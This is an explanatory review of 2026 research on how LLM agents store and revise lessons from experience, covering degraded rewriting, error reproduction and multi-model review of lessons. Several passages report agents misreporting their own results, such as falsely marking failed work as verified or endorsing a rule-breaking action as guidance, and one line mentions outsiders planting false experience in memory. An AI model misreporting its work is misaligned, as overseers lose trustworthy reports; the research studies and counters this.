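These figures suggest that selection explains much of the original drop. Since GPT-5.4 solved each of the 33 puzzles at least half the time, its average on any 19 of them was at most (33 × 58.5 − 14 × 50) / 19, or about 65%. If the original 19 were among them and the setup was the same, GPT-5.4 could not solve them reliably without memory either. Over ten repeats with the 19 puzzles, it averaged 55.8% with streamed lessons and 70.0% when it consolidated them in a batch. The gap was 14 points, compared with 42 in the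 single run.

The team also chose the puzzles in the larger set by their results without memory, so the first row of the table is probably a little too high, and its 33 out of 33 was certain in advance. The fall from 55.1% to 38.5% is the best evidence that continued rewriting did harm, because this selection can't explain it. GPT-5.4 had memory in both cases, and neither result determined which puzzles were in the set.

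After one round, GPT-5.4 failed 11 of the 33 puzzles in all ten runs (last column). For a puzzle it could solve half the time, the chance of ten failures in a row is about one in a thousand. It solved the other 22 about 83% of the time, much more often than the average without memory. The lessons evidently helped with some puzzles and made others impossible, which the average after one round barely shows.

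### Wrong grouping, lost conditions and narrow streams

The researchers trace the damage to three kinds of error in the lessons.

#### Wrong grouping

A model has to decide which attempts belong together before it can write a lesson about them. In a run with 19 puzzles of all six types, shown ten times, GPT-5.4 ended with a single lesson. The lesson was to find the largest shape, treat it as a frame, erase everything outside it and hollow out the shapes inside. On a new puzzle whose rule was to erase every shape of one color, GPT-5.4 followed this lesson and failed all ten test grids. Without memory, it passed all ten with a short program.

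The model could recognize the six puzzle types when it had time. An agent that managed its own store kept clean examples of all six, but only after 568 puzzles. Agents forced to consolidate after every eight puzzles often merged different types.

Failed attempts can lead to lessons that fit no type of puzzle. When the team included failures in the material, hoping that GPT-5.4 would use them to remove bad lessons, two of the model's final five lessons described a rule that no puzzle had, about shifting the strokes of letter-like shapes. The researchers traced the rule to a line of code that recurred in the failed programs.

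#### Lost conditions

Rewriting experience as a general lesson can also drop the condition under which the lesson holds. In an example from Lee and colleagues, an agent measuring a melting point should wait for the temperature to level off. If it follows the same advice when it only needs to check whether the temperature has passed a threshold, it keeps waiting after it has the answer.

In WebShop, a model wrote eight workflows from 128 purchases that had all earned perfect scores. One workflow told the agent to go to the next page of results if nothing suitable had appeared, but not when to stop. With this workflow in its prompt, GPT-5.4-mini turned the page 421 times in 50 tasks and completed 7 of them perfectly. When the researchers removed only this workflow, it turned the page 181 times and completed 14 perfectly. The same change raised GPT-5-mini's perfect completions from 18 to 23.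 These were single runs, so the exact gains are uncertain, but GPT-5.4-mini's drop in page turns is large and is consistent with the workflow's missing stopping condition.

In a longer run on ALFWorld's household tasks, repeated rewriting removed good advice. The run began with ten lessons that GPT-5.4 had written in one pass from 768 successful attempts. A much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, then rewrote the whole list 200 times, using six more attempts each time. An agent with 4 billion parameters solved 15 of 48 test tasks without memory, 35 with the lessons after 20 rewrites, and 15 again after 200. A larger agent solved 41 tasks with the original ten lessons, its best result, and 22 after the 200th rewrite.

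After 20 rewrites, the list still included the useful fact that an agent can cool an object by using the fridge while holding it, without putting it inside. After 200, that fact was gone, and 21 of the 38 lessons began with nearly the same advice to light objects with the desk lamp, which applies to only 8 of the 48 test tasks. Having a small model rewrite everything 200 times is a harsh test, and a stronger model might have kept the useful facts longer.

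ExpeL's voting system did not detect this kind of decay. In another ALFWorld run, its top insight began as specific advice for tasks such as examining an object under a lamp. It ended up telling the agent to prefer actions that advance the current subgoal, which any agent already does. By then it had 99 votes, most of them for earlier versions with a different meaning.

Rewriting can also make a claim stronger than the original. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) describes a memory that turned a person's plan to build an academy into a statement that she was already building it. Three models answering questions from distorted memories failed 84 to 93 percentage points more often than with correct ones. Removing the correct memory did slightly more damage, because the questions required it. The experiment tested facts about people rather than lessons for tasks, where an agent can often recover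 by checking its environment.

#### Narrow streams

The lessons became too specific when many updates in a row used puzzles of a single type. GPT-5.4 could still solve exact repeats but failed simple variations. ACE also produced overly specific lessons on ALFWorld. One lesson was to put a hot mug straight into the cabinet, although heating tasks can also end at a countertop, a shelf or a side table.

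A system could mix its tasks to try to prevent this, but that makes wrong grouping more likely. The team compared lessons written separately for each task with a single set covering all the tasks so far, using a sequence of 15 science tasks in the simulation ScienceWorld. The combined set scored 203 points lower and had about five times as many overgeneralized lessons, according to a model's labels.

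### Which part of the update does the damage

To separate the causes, the researchers changed what GPT-5.4 could see and do when it updated its lessons after each puzzle. The table gives its accuracy on test puzzles after 400 training puzzles.

| What the model may do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite its earlier lessons | 43.2% |
| Add lessons, with earlier ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, with earlier ones visible | 64.0% |
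| Add lessons, with earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the correct programs and write no lessons | 76.6% |

GPT-5.4 scored 38.6% without memory, so even the worst method helped a little. Deleting lessons helped, but rewriting them seems to have hurt. Showing the model its earlier lessons also hurt, presumably because mistakes in them influenced the new ones. But with eight puzzles per update, hiding the earlier lessons no longer helped, and it produced nearly five times as many entries because the model couldn't avoid duplicates. The three middle results have no reported variation between runs and seem to come from single runs on 50 puzzles, where each puzzle is worth two points.

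The researchers attribute the gap between 70.0% and 76.6% to information lost when the model first writes a lesson. However, GPT-5.4 scored 70.4% with raw records in ordinary language instead of code, almost the same as with lessons it had written once and not revised. The remaining gap may therefore come mostly from the difference between a program and a description of it.

Updating less often also helped. When agents were forced to consolidate, their average accuracy after 400 puzzles was 43.2% with an update after every puzzle and 59.0% with an update after every 32. Letting agents choose when to consolidate helped less consistently. The researchers report that agents given this choice kept mostly raw records and were twice as accurate as agents forced to consolidate. In the ten repeated runs, however, the choice raised accuracy by 6 points when agents updated after every puzzle, but lowered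 it by 8 points when they updated after every eight and by 4 points after every 32.

Instructing the agent to distrust its lessons recovered part of the lost accuracy. An automatic search found a prompt that raised accuracy with a badly degraded set of lessons from 47.9% to 66.3%. The prompt instructed the model to treat any stored strategy as a tentative hint and to ignore it if the examples suggested otherwise.

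### Newer models managing their own memory

Better models might avoid these mistakes if they could organize their memory as they liked. The team gave four models this freedom in OpenCode, a coding agent, with each model at its highest reasoning setting. The models could inspect, revise and delete any entry.

| Model | Solved without memory, of 50 | Best result during the run | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
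| GPT-5.5 | 39 | 40 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 29 | 24 |
| GLM 5.2 | 11 | 22 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14 | 20 | 9 |

All four models reached their best result within the first 128 steps and then declined. Part of the decline is an artifact, because a series that varies randomly will usually end below its highest point. Comparing the final results with the results without memory avoids this problem. Together, the four models solved 84 puzzles without memory and 78 at the end, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Only Claude Sonnet 5 finished higher than it started.

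The same caution applies to the team's test of seven published memory systems, which measured how far each system fell from its own best result. Some drops were far too large to be noise, such as ACE's 50-point drop on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps, but others were under one point.

### How a deleted error comes back

Finding and deleting bad lessons may not get rid of their errors, as Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) explain in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. A lesson affects the agent's actions, which the system records. If a model later writes new lessons from those records, it can write the same error again without ever seeing the original lesson. Wang et al. call this error reproduction.

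The bar's false lesson about the date library could return this way. Suppose the agent follows it at three other bars, upgrading the library and restarting the program each time, and the totals are right afterwards. The system's owner then learns that the old library was fine and deletes the lesson. The three trajectories remain, each showing an upgrade followed by a success. A model used to find patterns in them could easily produce the lesson that the upgrade fixes low totals. The new lesson would appear better supported than the old one, which came from a single repair.

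Here the error passes from a lesson to a trajectory and back to a lesson, whereas in the copying that Xiong and colleagues found, one wrong output leads directly to another.

For a single act of writing a lesson, the chance that an error returns and stays is

*q* · *α* · *η*

where *q* is the chance that the model reads a record made with a bad lesson in the prompt, *α* is the chance that it then writes a bad lesson, and *η* is the chance that this lesson passes the admission check. If *q* is 0.5, *α* is 0.4 and *η* is 0.5, the result is 10%. Deleting the original lesson leaves its old records in the store, so *q* may stay high for a long time. Lowering it directly requires provenance, because the system has to know which lessons were in the prompt when it made each record. A better admission check lowers *η* instead. The formula covers one step only, so it doesn't imply that errors multiply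 over time.

Wang and colleagues looked for this pattern in the histories of their own agents. They flagged a lesson as bad if the agent's success rate was at least five points lower on tasks where it had retrieved the lesson than on other tasks. In most of the six settings, lessons with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged, by up to 55 points.

This evidence is only correlational. Some lessons concern hard tasks, which the agent fails more often whatever the lesson contains. New lessons written from the same tasks would be flagged for the same reason, even if they inherited no errors from the old ones. A lesson could also be flagged after as few as three retrievals, and the paper doesn't report how many lessons were in each group. Error reproduction is plausible, but these figures don't show how often it happens.

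### Writing guidance for one task and discarding it

The design that Wang and colleagues propose, called Anti-Persistence, never stores a lesson. It keeps trajectories and their outcomes, and for each new task it uses them in one of four ways:

- Direct use: the agent reads the most similar trajectories themselves.
- Imitation: a model extracts useful patterns of action from successes.
- Strategy: a model writes a plan based on successes.
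- Correction: a model lists mistakes to avoid, based on failures and, if possible, one success.

The agent attempts the task with this guidance, and the system then discards the guidance but keeps the new trajectory. To choose among the four, the system looks at up to ten attempts at similar tasks. If *n* is the number of those attempts, *n*ₘ is the number that used method *m*, and *r̂*ₘ is their average reward, the system picks the method with the highest value of

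*r̂*ₘ + 0.5 · √(ln *n* / *n*ₘ)

A success earns a reward of 1, minus 0.05 if writing the guidance took an extra call to the model. The average gives more weight to recent attempts and closer matches. The second term favors methods with few attempts, so the system doesn't abandon a method after a single failure.

In an example constructed for the paper, the agent has to heat an egg and put it on the dining table. Correction has an average reward of 0.65 from two attempts, and its score of 0.65 + 0.54 = 1.19 is the highest of the four. A model then reads records of three failures and writes rules that each address a mistake in one of them. The rules say that the agent should hold an object before heating it, heat it before putting it down, and go straight to the microwave instead of searching the cabinets.

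The researchers tested this with three open models on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, for nine settings in total. The agents went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks, then attempted held-out tasks with their memory frozen.

| Method | Average success over nine settings |
|---|---|
| No memory (ReAct) | 40.6% |
| Stored lessons | 49.0% |
| Stored lessons and trajectories | 49.3% |
| Reflexion | 52.9% |
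| Stored trajectories | 53.5% |
| Anti-Persistence | 59.9% |

Anti-Persistence led in seven settings. With Gemma 4, Reflexion beat it on ALFWorld (98.0% to 97.3%), and storing both lessons and trajectories beat it on ScienceWorld (56.3% to 54.1%). Each difference is about one task. The extra calls for writing guidance did not raise the average number of calls per task, partly because the agent often used trajectories directly.

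Agents with stored lessons did better than agents with no memory in all nine settings, despite the paper's title. But the lessons were usually less useful than the trajectories they came from.

A more direct test compared discarding the guidance with storing it for later tasks.

| Model and benchmark | Guidance discarded | Guidance stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% |
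| Llama 4 Scout, WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Storing the guidance canceled nearly all the benefit of memory for Llama 4 Scout, which scored 29.3% and 33.3% with no memory. Qwen3-Coder-Next lost much less. Part of the harm may have come from storing guidance that the model had written for one particular task, and lessons written for general use might have done better. The comparison also does not show that errors carried over into new lessons, because an agent can fail just by retrieving unsuitable guidance.

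The advantage over stored trajectories also depends on how many records the system retrieves and how quickly it discounts old results. With Qwen3-Coder-Next on WebShop, Anti-Persistence scored 54.0% against 50.7% for stored trajectories, but the eight other reported settings scored between 44.7% and 50.0%. On ALFWorld, all eight alternatives still beat stored trajectories.

An agent that discards everything also loses its reliable lessons, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. In a small test on 30 AppWorld tasks, Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 23% without any skills, 40% with correct skills written by GPT-5.5, and 20% with skills that covered the same subjects but contained a wrong rule. The content of the skills clearly mattered here, unlike in the experiments where Zhao, Wang and colleagues replaced lessons with symbols. The correct skills were probably more precise than most lessons that agents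 write for themselves.

Keeping only good lessons is difficult. When GPT-5.5 screened new skills before storage, an agent that relied on stored lessons improved from 38.7% to 46.0% on WebShop. But adding the screened skills to Anti-Persistence lowered its score from 56.0% to 44.0%, so a skill that passes review can still interfere with better guidance.

### When general lessons help

ARC-AGI Stream's test puzzles use the same six ways of selecting shapes as the stored puzzles. This favors raw records, because a correct program for an earlier puzzle may need only a small change. General lessons should be more useful when new tasks are less like the old ones.

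In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this on six coding benchmarks, ranging from short competition problems to repairs of large programs. For each benchmark, the agent could retrieve memories only from the other five. GPT-5-mini had three attempts at each task, and the table gives the share of tasks it solved at least once.

| Memory from other benchmarks | Tasks solved |
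|---|---|
| None | 52.3% |
| Trajectories | 53.4% |
| Workflows | 53.8% |
| Summaries of one attempt | 54.6% |
| General insights | 56.0% |

The order is the reverse of what the ARC-AGI Stream team found, and one failure shows why. An agent retrieved a trajectory from a task about predicting house prices and copied its commands. The program crashed because one command used an option that the installed version of a software library no longer accepted. With a general insight from the same benchmark instead, the agent first read how the evaluator would score its predictions, then adapted its own code and succeeded.

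Most of the benefit came from advice about how to work, such as inspecting code before editing it and testing changes afterwards, and only 5.5% came from specific algorithms. Even general advice sometimes did harm, as when an agent trusted its own quick tests and missed a requirement.

The percentages correspond to 275 of 491 tasks solved with insights, 262 with trajectories and 257 without memory. These differences are small, and chance could account for much of the gap between insights and trajectories. The system also searched for trajectories differently from the other kinds of memory. But Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek V3.2 also gained from insights, by 1.8 and 2.6 points. The model never revised an insight after writing it, so this result doesn't conflict with the evidence against repeated rewriting.

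Raw records also take more tokens to process as they accumulate. In ARC-AGI Stream, showing a model 400 small puzzles with their solutions took about 250,000 tokens, and showing it 1,200 took about 733,000. The models handled the longer prompt with only about a two-point drop in accuracy, but an agent would have to process all of it for every new task. Retrieving fewer records saves tokens but can remove much of their advantage. On ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded on 91% of tasks with all the stored attempts, 77% with a sample of 16, and 75% with ACE. These records were not entirely raw, because a model had already summarized each attempt.

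Separate records also leave the agent to work out what they have in common. Records of ten repairs at ten bars may contain ten different file names and error messages, while the useful fact is that a restart clears an outdated list. Repeated consolidation doesn't always damage this kind of lesson. In one selected example from *Use and Disuse* (2026), a series of ALFWorld tasks, advice about using a desk lamp gained support from tasks with different objects and became more general, while the details of individual tasks faded.

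Some systems keep both detailed records and general lessons. *Learning How to Remember* (2026) describes one that arranges memories in levels, from raw trajectories to general procedures. It uses the detailed records when a new task closely resembles an old one and the more general levels when it doesn't. *Agent Memory Distillation* (2026) also combined the two, giving weaker models memory drawn from a stronger model's attempts. Adding concrete examples of parts of a task to general workflows raised the success of Qwen3-4B, a small model, by 25 points on AppWorld.

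## Reviewing a lesson before it is stored, 2026

An error in a stored lesson can do damage long after the task that produced it, so it makes sense to check lessons before storing them. Many agents leave this check to the model that did the task. In ReasoningBank, for example, the same model carries out the task, judges whether it succeeded and writes the lesson. If that model misunderstood a rule during the task, it will probably repeat the misunderstanding when it judges the attempt and writes the lesson.

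If a model misreads the rules on 10 of 100 tasks, it could miss all ten errors when it reviews its own work. A second model that misreads the rules just as often, but independently of the first, would miss about one of them.

### The self-confirmation trap

In *Beyond Self-Reflection*, Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe a "self-confirmation trap", in which an agent makes an error, endorses it when reflecting on the attempt, and stores it as guidance. In their example, the rules forbid using a travel certificate to pay for a reservation change. The agent tries to do so, and the payment fails. The agent concludes that it took the steps in the wrong order and stores advice to reorder them and try again, so an agent that follows this advice will repeat the forbidden payment attempt.

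A lesson counts as a trap only if the task, the rules or the feedback show that the agent did something wrong, and the lesson recommends or justifies what it did. An accurate record of the failure, such as "The payment failed because certificates can't pay for changes", is not a trap, because it steers the next agent away from the mistake. The definition also excludes errors that first appear when a model writes the lesson, such as the wrong grouping of puzzles in ARC-AGI Stream.

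### Execute, distill, verify

As a remedy, Zhu and colleagues propose Execute-Distill-Verify (EDV), which divides the work among three models: MiniMax-M2.1, Mimo-V2-Flash and GLM-4.7. For each task, two of them act and the third writes the lessons.

1. **Execute.** Each of the two acting models attempts the task twice from the beginning, without seeing the other's work. This produces four trajectories.
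2. **Distill.** The third model reads all four, along with the task, the rules and the feedback from the tools. It picks the best attempt, putting compliance with the rules first, then accuracy, then efficiency. It compares this attempt with the others and proposes one to three lessons, each with the conditions under which it applies.
3. **Verify.** The two acting models separately review each proposed lesson against the same evidence. Their instructions are to reject by default and to accept only lessons that are specific, useful, not redundant and supported by the trajectories. A lesson enters the store only if both approve it.

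None of the models has access to a reference answer or an official result during this process. Once the store is complete, it stays fixed, and a single model uses it on the test tasks.

If one of four attempts at the bar's program restarted it without changing the date library, the third model could use that attempt as evidence that the restart was enough.

### Fewer traps in the store

Zhu and colleagues counted the traps using customer-service tasks from the retail part of τ²-Bench on which at least one attempt had failed. Three people read each stored lesson with its source material, without knowing which method had produced it. They decided by majority whether the lesson was a trap, and also rated its correctness from 1 to 5.

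| Method | Lessons that were traps | Average correctness |
|---|---|---|
| The acting model reflects on one attempt | 22% | 3.5 |
| ReasoningBank, one attempt | 16% | 3.8 |
| ReasoningBank, comparing four attempts | 11% | 4.0 |
| EDV | 5% | 4.5 |

The comparison between the last two rows is the most useful, because both methods used four attempts per task. But the paper doesn't report how many lessons each method stored, so a lower rate of traps could still mean more traps in total. For example, 100 lessons with a trap rate of 11% would include 11 traps, while 300 lessons with a rate of 5% would include 15. The paper also doesn't report how often the three readers agreed.

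### What two reviewers keep and reject

A second test isolated the review step by applying different acceptance rules to the same pool of proposed lessons. People labeled each lesson correct or incorrect, and 80% were correct. The table scales the results to 100 candidates, 80 correct and 20 wrong, and rounds them to whole lessons.

| Acceptance rule | Correct lessons kept, of 80 | Wrong lessons kept, of 20 | Correct share of what remains |
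|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 80 | 20 | 80.0% |
| Reviewer A approves | 72 | 8 | 90.0% |
| Reviewer B approves | 70 | 6 | 91.7% |
| Both approve | 66 | 2 | 96.5% |
| Random choice of equal size | 54 | 14 | 80.0% |

The last column is the rule's precision. *ConsistencyGate* (2026), which studies the same problem for stored facts, calls 100% minus the precision the contamination rate. Here that rate is 20% before review and 3.5% after it.

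Unanimous review removes about 18 wrong lessons and 14 correct ones. If all correct lessons do equal good and all wrong ones do equal harm, the review helps overall when the harm from a wrong lesson is at least 0.8 times the benefit of a correct one. The real loss may be smaller than 14 correct lessons, because reviewers are also instructed to reject lessons that are true but obvious.

The 96.5% depends on the share of proposed lessons that were correct. Both reviewers approved 82% of the correct lessons and 12% of the wrong ones, so approval multiplies the odds that a lesson is correct by 0.82/0.12, or about 6.8. The same rule gave the share of valid rationales in STaR. Here, the odds rise from 4:1 to about 27:1. If only half of the proposed lessons were correct, 87% of the lessons stored after the same review would be correct.

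The two reviewers also seem to have seldom made the same mistakes. Reviewer A accepted 40% of the wrong lessons, reviewer B accepted 32%, and 12% were accepted by both. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept 0.40 × 0.32, or 12.8%, which is close to the actual overlap. But Zhu and colleagues don't give the number of lessons. The percentages would fit a pool of only 125, in which case the 12% would be three lessons, so this is weak evidence that the models' errors are independent.

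### Whether the agent does better

The researchers tested the finished stores on three τ²-Bench domains: airline, retail and telecom. In the main experiment, the agent attempted the same tasks that had produced the lessons. In a second experiment, they split each domain's tasks in half, built a store from one half and tested it on the other, then swapped the halves. MiniMax-M2.1 was the agent in every test, and the table gives its average success rate.

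| Method | Same tasks | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| The acting model reflects on one attempt | 77.7% | 76.5% |
| ReasoningBank, one attempt | 79.0% | 77.9% |
| ReasoningBank, comparing four attempts | 82.3% | 81.1% |
| EDV | 86.6% | 85.1% |

The held-out column is good evidence that EDV's lessons transfer to new tasks in the same domain. Reflection by the acting model alone barely helped on those tasks. EDV's scores are averages over three complete runs. It led in all three domains, and its largest gain over ReasoningBank was in telecom (97.2% against 91.4%). Neither experiment tested lessons from one domain on tasks in another.

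Much of this gain comes from parts of EDV other than the review. The researchers compared several versions on the retail tasks that had produced the lessons. They measured the tokens used to build each store relative to one attempt with reflection, and the tokens used to solve the test tasks relative to an agent without memory.

| Version | Tokens to build the store | Tokens to solve the tasks | Success |
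|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank, four attempts | 1.63 | 0.89 | 86.0% |
| The same, with two reviewers | 1.86 | 0.87 | 86.4% |
| EDV without review | 1.75 | 0.85 | 87.1% |
| EDV | 1.85 | 0.79 | 88.6% |
| EDV with MiniMax-M2.1 in every role | 1.85 | 0.84 | 86.6% |

In EDV, the review step raised success by 1.5 points. It used about 6% more tokens during construction but about 7% fewer on every later task, so it could reduce total token use if agents use the store often. Adding the same kind of review to ReasoningBank raised success by only 0.4 points. Review may help more when the proposed lessons are already better, but both differences are small and reported without any measure of variation between runs.

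Using different models appears to matter at least as much. When MiniMax-M2.1 did the acting, writing and reviewing, EDV beat the four-attempt version of ReasoningBank, which used the same model, by only 0.6 points. The best single-model version of EDV, with GLM-4.7 in every role, reached 87.1%. The mixed version may do better because its reviewers make different mistakes, or because the other two models supply information that MiniMax-M2.1 lacks. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

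In another comparison, with GLM-4.7 solving the tasks, success with ReasoningBank fell from 82.5% to 79.3% as the number of retrieved lessons rose from one to three, while success with EDV rose from 86.0% to 88.6%. This is consistent with EDV's store containing fewer wrong lessons, but ReasoningBank's decline could also be due to lessons that were correct but irrelevant. In a separate experiment, Zhu and colleagues removed or corrected traps that the agent had retrieved, and the agent repeated the errors less often.

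### What the evidence can't show a reviewer

EDV's reviewers read the existing trajectories and do not run anything. They can catch the travel certificate because they can see the rule against it. But if every attempt included the upgrade, they could easily approve the bar's lesson, because no rule forbids upgrades.

In EDV, the models that attempted the task don't write the lesson, but they do review it. A model that misunderstood the task may approve a lesson that repeats the misunderstanding, although the other reviewer can still reject it. If both models learned the same false belief in training, requiring them to agree does not protect against it. The people who labeled the lessons worked from the same kind of record, so the researchers' figures could also count a lesson as correct when its error does not show in the record.

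Old errors can influence the review itself. The reviewers' prompt puts the official rules and the lessons retrieved from memory in the same field, so a false lesson from an earlier task could look like a rule. A reviewer might then approve a new lesson because it agrees with the old one. Separate fields would let reviewers distinguish the rules from the lessons and give the rules priority.

### An external verdict in place of the agent's own

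When a reliable test is available, a system can use it instead of the agent's own judgment to decide whether the agent succeeded. *Self-Evolving Beyond Human-Crafted Experience for EDA Scripting* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) does this for an agent that writes programs for chip-design software. The agent tests its own program and reports whether it works. A hidden test then gives the official result, which replaces the agent's report before any model writes a lesson.

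To measure the effect, the researchers had a model write lessons from the records of 24 failed tasks, with and without the replacement. When the model relied on the agent's report, 12 of the 24 tasks produced at least one entry falsely marked as verified.

If a program passes the agent's own test but fails the hidden one, the agent can't learn about the real fault from its log, which contains only errors it has already fixed. Liu and colleagues therefore handle these cases separately. Without this separate handling, the model wrote 54 entries instead of 37, and the additional ones came from errors that had already been fixed.

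These counts show what would have entered the store, but not how much it would have harmed the agent's performance. The full system raised success on 40 held-out tasks from 66.0% to 80.0%, averaged over five runs. With advice written by an experienced engineer, the success rate was 77.5%, equivalent to one task fewer. The replay could not test two of the system's other checks, one of which needs several rounds of experience before it has any effect.

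The hidden test is still an outcome check, so this system could have marked the bar's false lesson as verified.

### Grading lessons instead of only accepting or rejecting them

A store can keep uncertain lessons without treating them as established if it records how reliable each item is. Liu and colleagues grade each item as verified, unverified or a pitfall, which is a warning about a mistake. Putting pitfalls into the prompt at the start lowered success on a set of 20 tasks from 88% to 80%, probably because it is rarely possible to tell from a task's description which mistake the agent will make. The system therefore retrieves a pitfall only after a matching error occurs.

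Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *MemGuard*, use a more detailed grade. A model rates each attempt from 1 to 5 on four criteria: whether the agent completed the task, whether the evidence is consistent, whether the actions were valid, and whether the approach is general. If *p*ⱼ(*v*) is the probability that the model assigns to score *v* on criterion *j*, the overall rating is

*R* = ¼ · Σⱼ Σᵥ *p*ⱼ(*v*) · (*v* − 1)/4

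which runs from 0 to 1. When the result is near the borderline or the criteria disagree, the model rates the attempt again, once with a focus on the evidence and once with a focus on risks. A lesson becomes active if *R* is at least 0.70 and a separate measure of confidence is at least 0.60. Otherwise the system rejects it, keeps it as provisional or stores it as a warning.

An average lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another. Suppose the model gives the bar's repair 5 for completion, 5 for valid actions, and 3 each for evidence and generality, all with certainty. The rating is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/4 = 0.75, which is above the threshold. The model also grades the attempt as a whole, and every lesson drawn from it starts with that grade, so a false explanation of a successful repair would start with a good grade.

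MemGuard's verifier judged 9.3% of incomplete tasks to be complete, according to a check of almost 52,000 of its decisions against official results. In a sample of 60 wrongly accepted attempts, later steps, such as provisional status and checks for conflicts with other items, blocked the lessons from 38 attempts before they became active but let through those from the other 22.

Keeping the verifier's grades after a lesson is accepted appears to help. When the researchers used the verifier only to accept or reject lessons and then discarded its grades, the agent did worse in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by 1.1 to 6.4 points. The full system also merges duplicates and archives old items, so the grades may not account for the whole difference.

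### Recording the source, the evidence and the conditions

Outsiders can also plant false experience in a store, as Ding and colleagues warn, so a review has to consider where an item came from as well as whether it looks correct.

Zep, a company that sells memory for agents, grades each outcome by who checked it. Chalef, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Learning by Doing*, describe three levels: no check, a report by the agent itself, and an independent check by a registered tool, an authorized person or an external system. The service sets the level based on who submits the result, so an agent can't label its own report as an independent check. Only successes with an independent check can support a new skill. Chalef and colleagues acknowledge that knowing who submitted a result doesn't guarantee that it is correct.

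Zep also separates writing from checking. One model proposes a skill and cites the recorded events behind each claim. Ordinary code confirms that those events exist, and another model decides whether they support each claim. Failed attempts can support a warning but never a step in a procedure. A failed attempt and its successful retry count as a single piece of evidence, so an agent cannot build up support by repeating one task. A skill supported by only one piece of evidence stays provisional.

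The bar's lesson could cite two real events, the installation of the library and the successful test. The second model may or may not notice that they don't establish a cause. The company's main experiments compare agents with and without skills, so they don't measure how many errors these checks catch.

Stating the conditions in the entry gives the next agent something to check. *EvoSpatial* (Yu, Lian and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that answers spatial questions about images and stores each skill with instructions on when to use it, when not to, and how to verify the result. One skill began as a faulty judgment that two objects weren't touching because their centers were far apart. The revised skill has the agent inspect the objects' nearest surfaces instead. On held-out tasks, the agent averaged 65.4% with the full skills and 63.6% with the verification instructions removed from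 both the skills and the advice on using them.

EvoSpatial receives no correct answers while it learns, so a model judges whether the evidence supports each use of a skill. Its judgments matched people's in 85.3% of cases, and it accepted 8% of unsupported uses. A new skill stays on probation until the judge has found support for it on two different tasks. The same underlying model acts, writes and judges, in separate sessions. Using separate sessions prevents the judge from continuing the agent's line of thought, but doesn't remove errors the model makes in every session.

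Written conditions can also be unreliable when the evidence behind them is weak. The agents in *Auto-Alpha* (Cai, Deng and colleagues, 2026) look for rules that predict which stocks will do well, and keep a library of lessons from their research. One agent tested an idea about how markets react to companies' losses, and the idea failed. The agent reported the failure and did not reverse the rule to get a better score, so its record was not a self-confirmation trap. But it then turned this single investigation into a broad explanation of how the market works. People confirm each stock-picking rule before it enters Auto-Alpha's library of rules, but the paper describes no such step for lessons. Cai and colleagues recommend storing each lesson with its original run and setting, so that a later agent can see how little evidence an explanation has and test it again.

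## Testing stored experience by running it again, and withdrawing it when it fails

Running the bar's repair again could show whether the upgrade or the restart fixed the program. The same approach works for lessons in general. An agent attempts the same tasks with the lesson in its prompt, without it, and with a corrected version.

### One lesson, three conditions

Zhu and colleagues ran this test on self-confirmation traps, which are lessons that recommend repeating a mistake the agent made. They used customer-service tasks that had not been used to build the store, and chose cases where the system retrieved a lesson that people had confirmed was a trap. For each case, they specified in advance which error to look for.

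MiniMax-M2.1 then attempted the cases in fresh sessions. The researchers left the lesson in place, deleted it without a replacement, or corrected its false claim without revealing the task's answer. The other retrieved lessons stayed the same. People who didn't know which version the agent had seen judged whether it repeated the error.

| Lesson in the prompt | Runs | Error repeated | Task succeeded |
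|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 50% | 40% |
| Removed | 60 | 30% | 55% |
| Corrected | 60 | 20% | 65% |

The agent made the error in 30% of runs even without the lesson, so the lesson accounts for about 20 of the 50 percentage points. The original and corrected versions both put a lesson in the same position, so the 25-point difference in success comes from the lesson's content rather than the mere presence of text.

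### How many runs a test needs

If the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference between two success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, with *n* runs each, is

SE = √( [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *n* )

The standard error of the gain from removing the lesson is √((0.24 + 0.2475)/60), or about 9 points. The 15-point gain is therefore about 1.7 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of 1.96. The 25-point gain from correcting the lesson is convincing, at 2.8 standard errors. Correction beat removal by 10 points, or 1.1 standard errors, so the experiment doesn't show that correcting a bad lesson is better than deleting it.

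These figures are only a guide, because the runs were not independent. Zhu and colleagues state that the 60 runs are not 60 different tasks, but don't report how many tasks there were. If there were 12 tasks with five runs each, and all five runs of a task gave the same result, each condition would have only 12 independent observations.

The number of runs needed per condition to detect a given difference is roughly

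*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting a rise from 40% to 55% takes about 170 runs per condition, but most effects are smaller. On held-out retail tasks, the whole store built by Execute-Distill-Verify (EDV) raised success from 82.2% to 87.0%, and detecting that rise takes about 880 runs per condition.

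A single success is very weak evidence that a lesson helps, even if the evaluator never makes a mistake. Suppose an agent succeeds 87.0% of the time if the lesson helps and 82.2% of the time if it does nothing. One success multiplies the odds that the lesson helps by 0.870/0.822, or about 1.06, which raises a probability of 50% to about 51%. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 from there would take 53 successes in a row.

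Testing every lesson this way takes many runs. The chip-design agent studied by Liu and colleagues had 334 entries in its store. Testing each entry with 170 runs per condition would take more than 113,000 runs and would still miss many effects smaller than 15 points.

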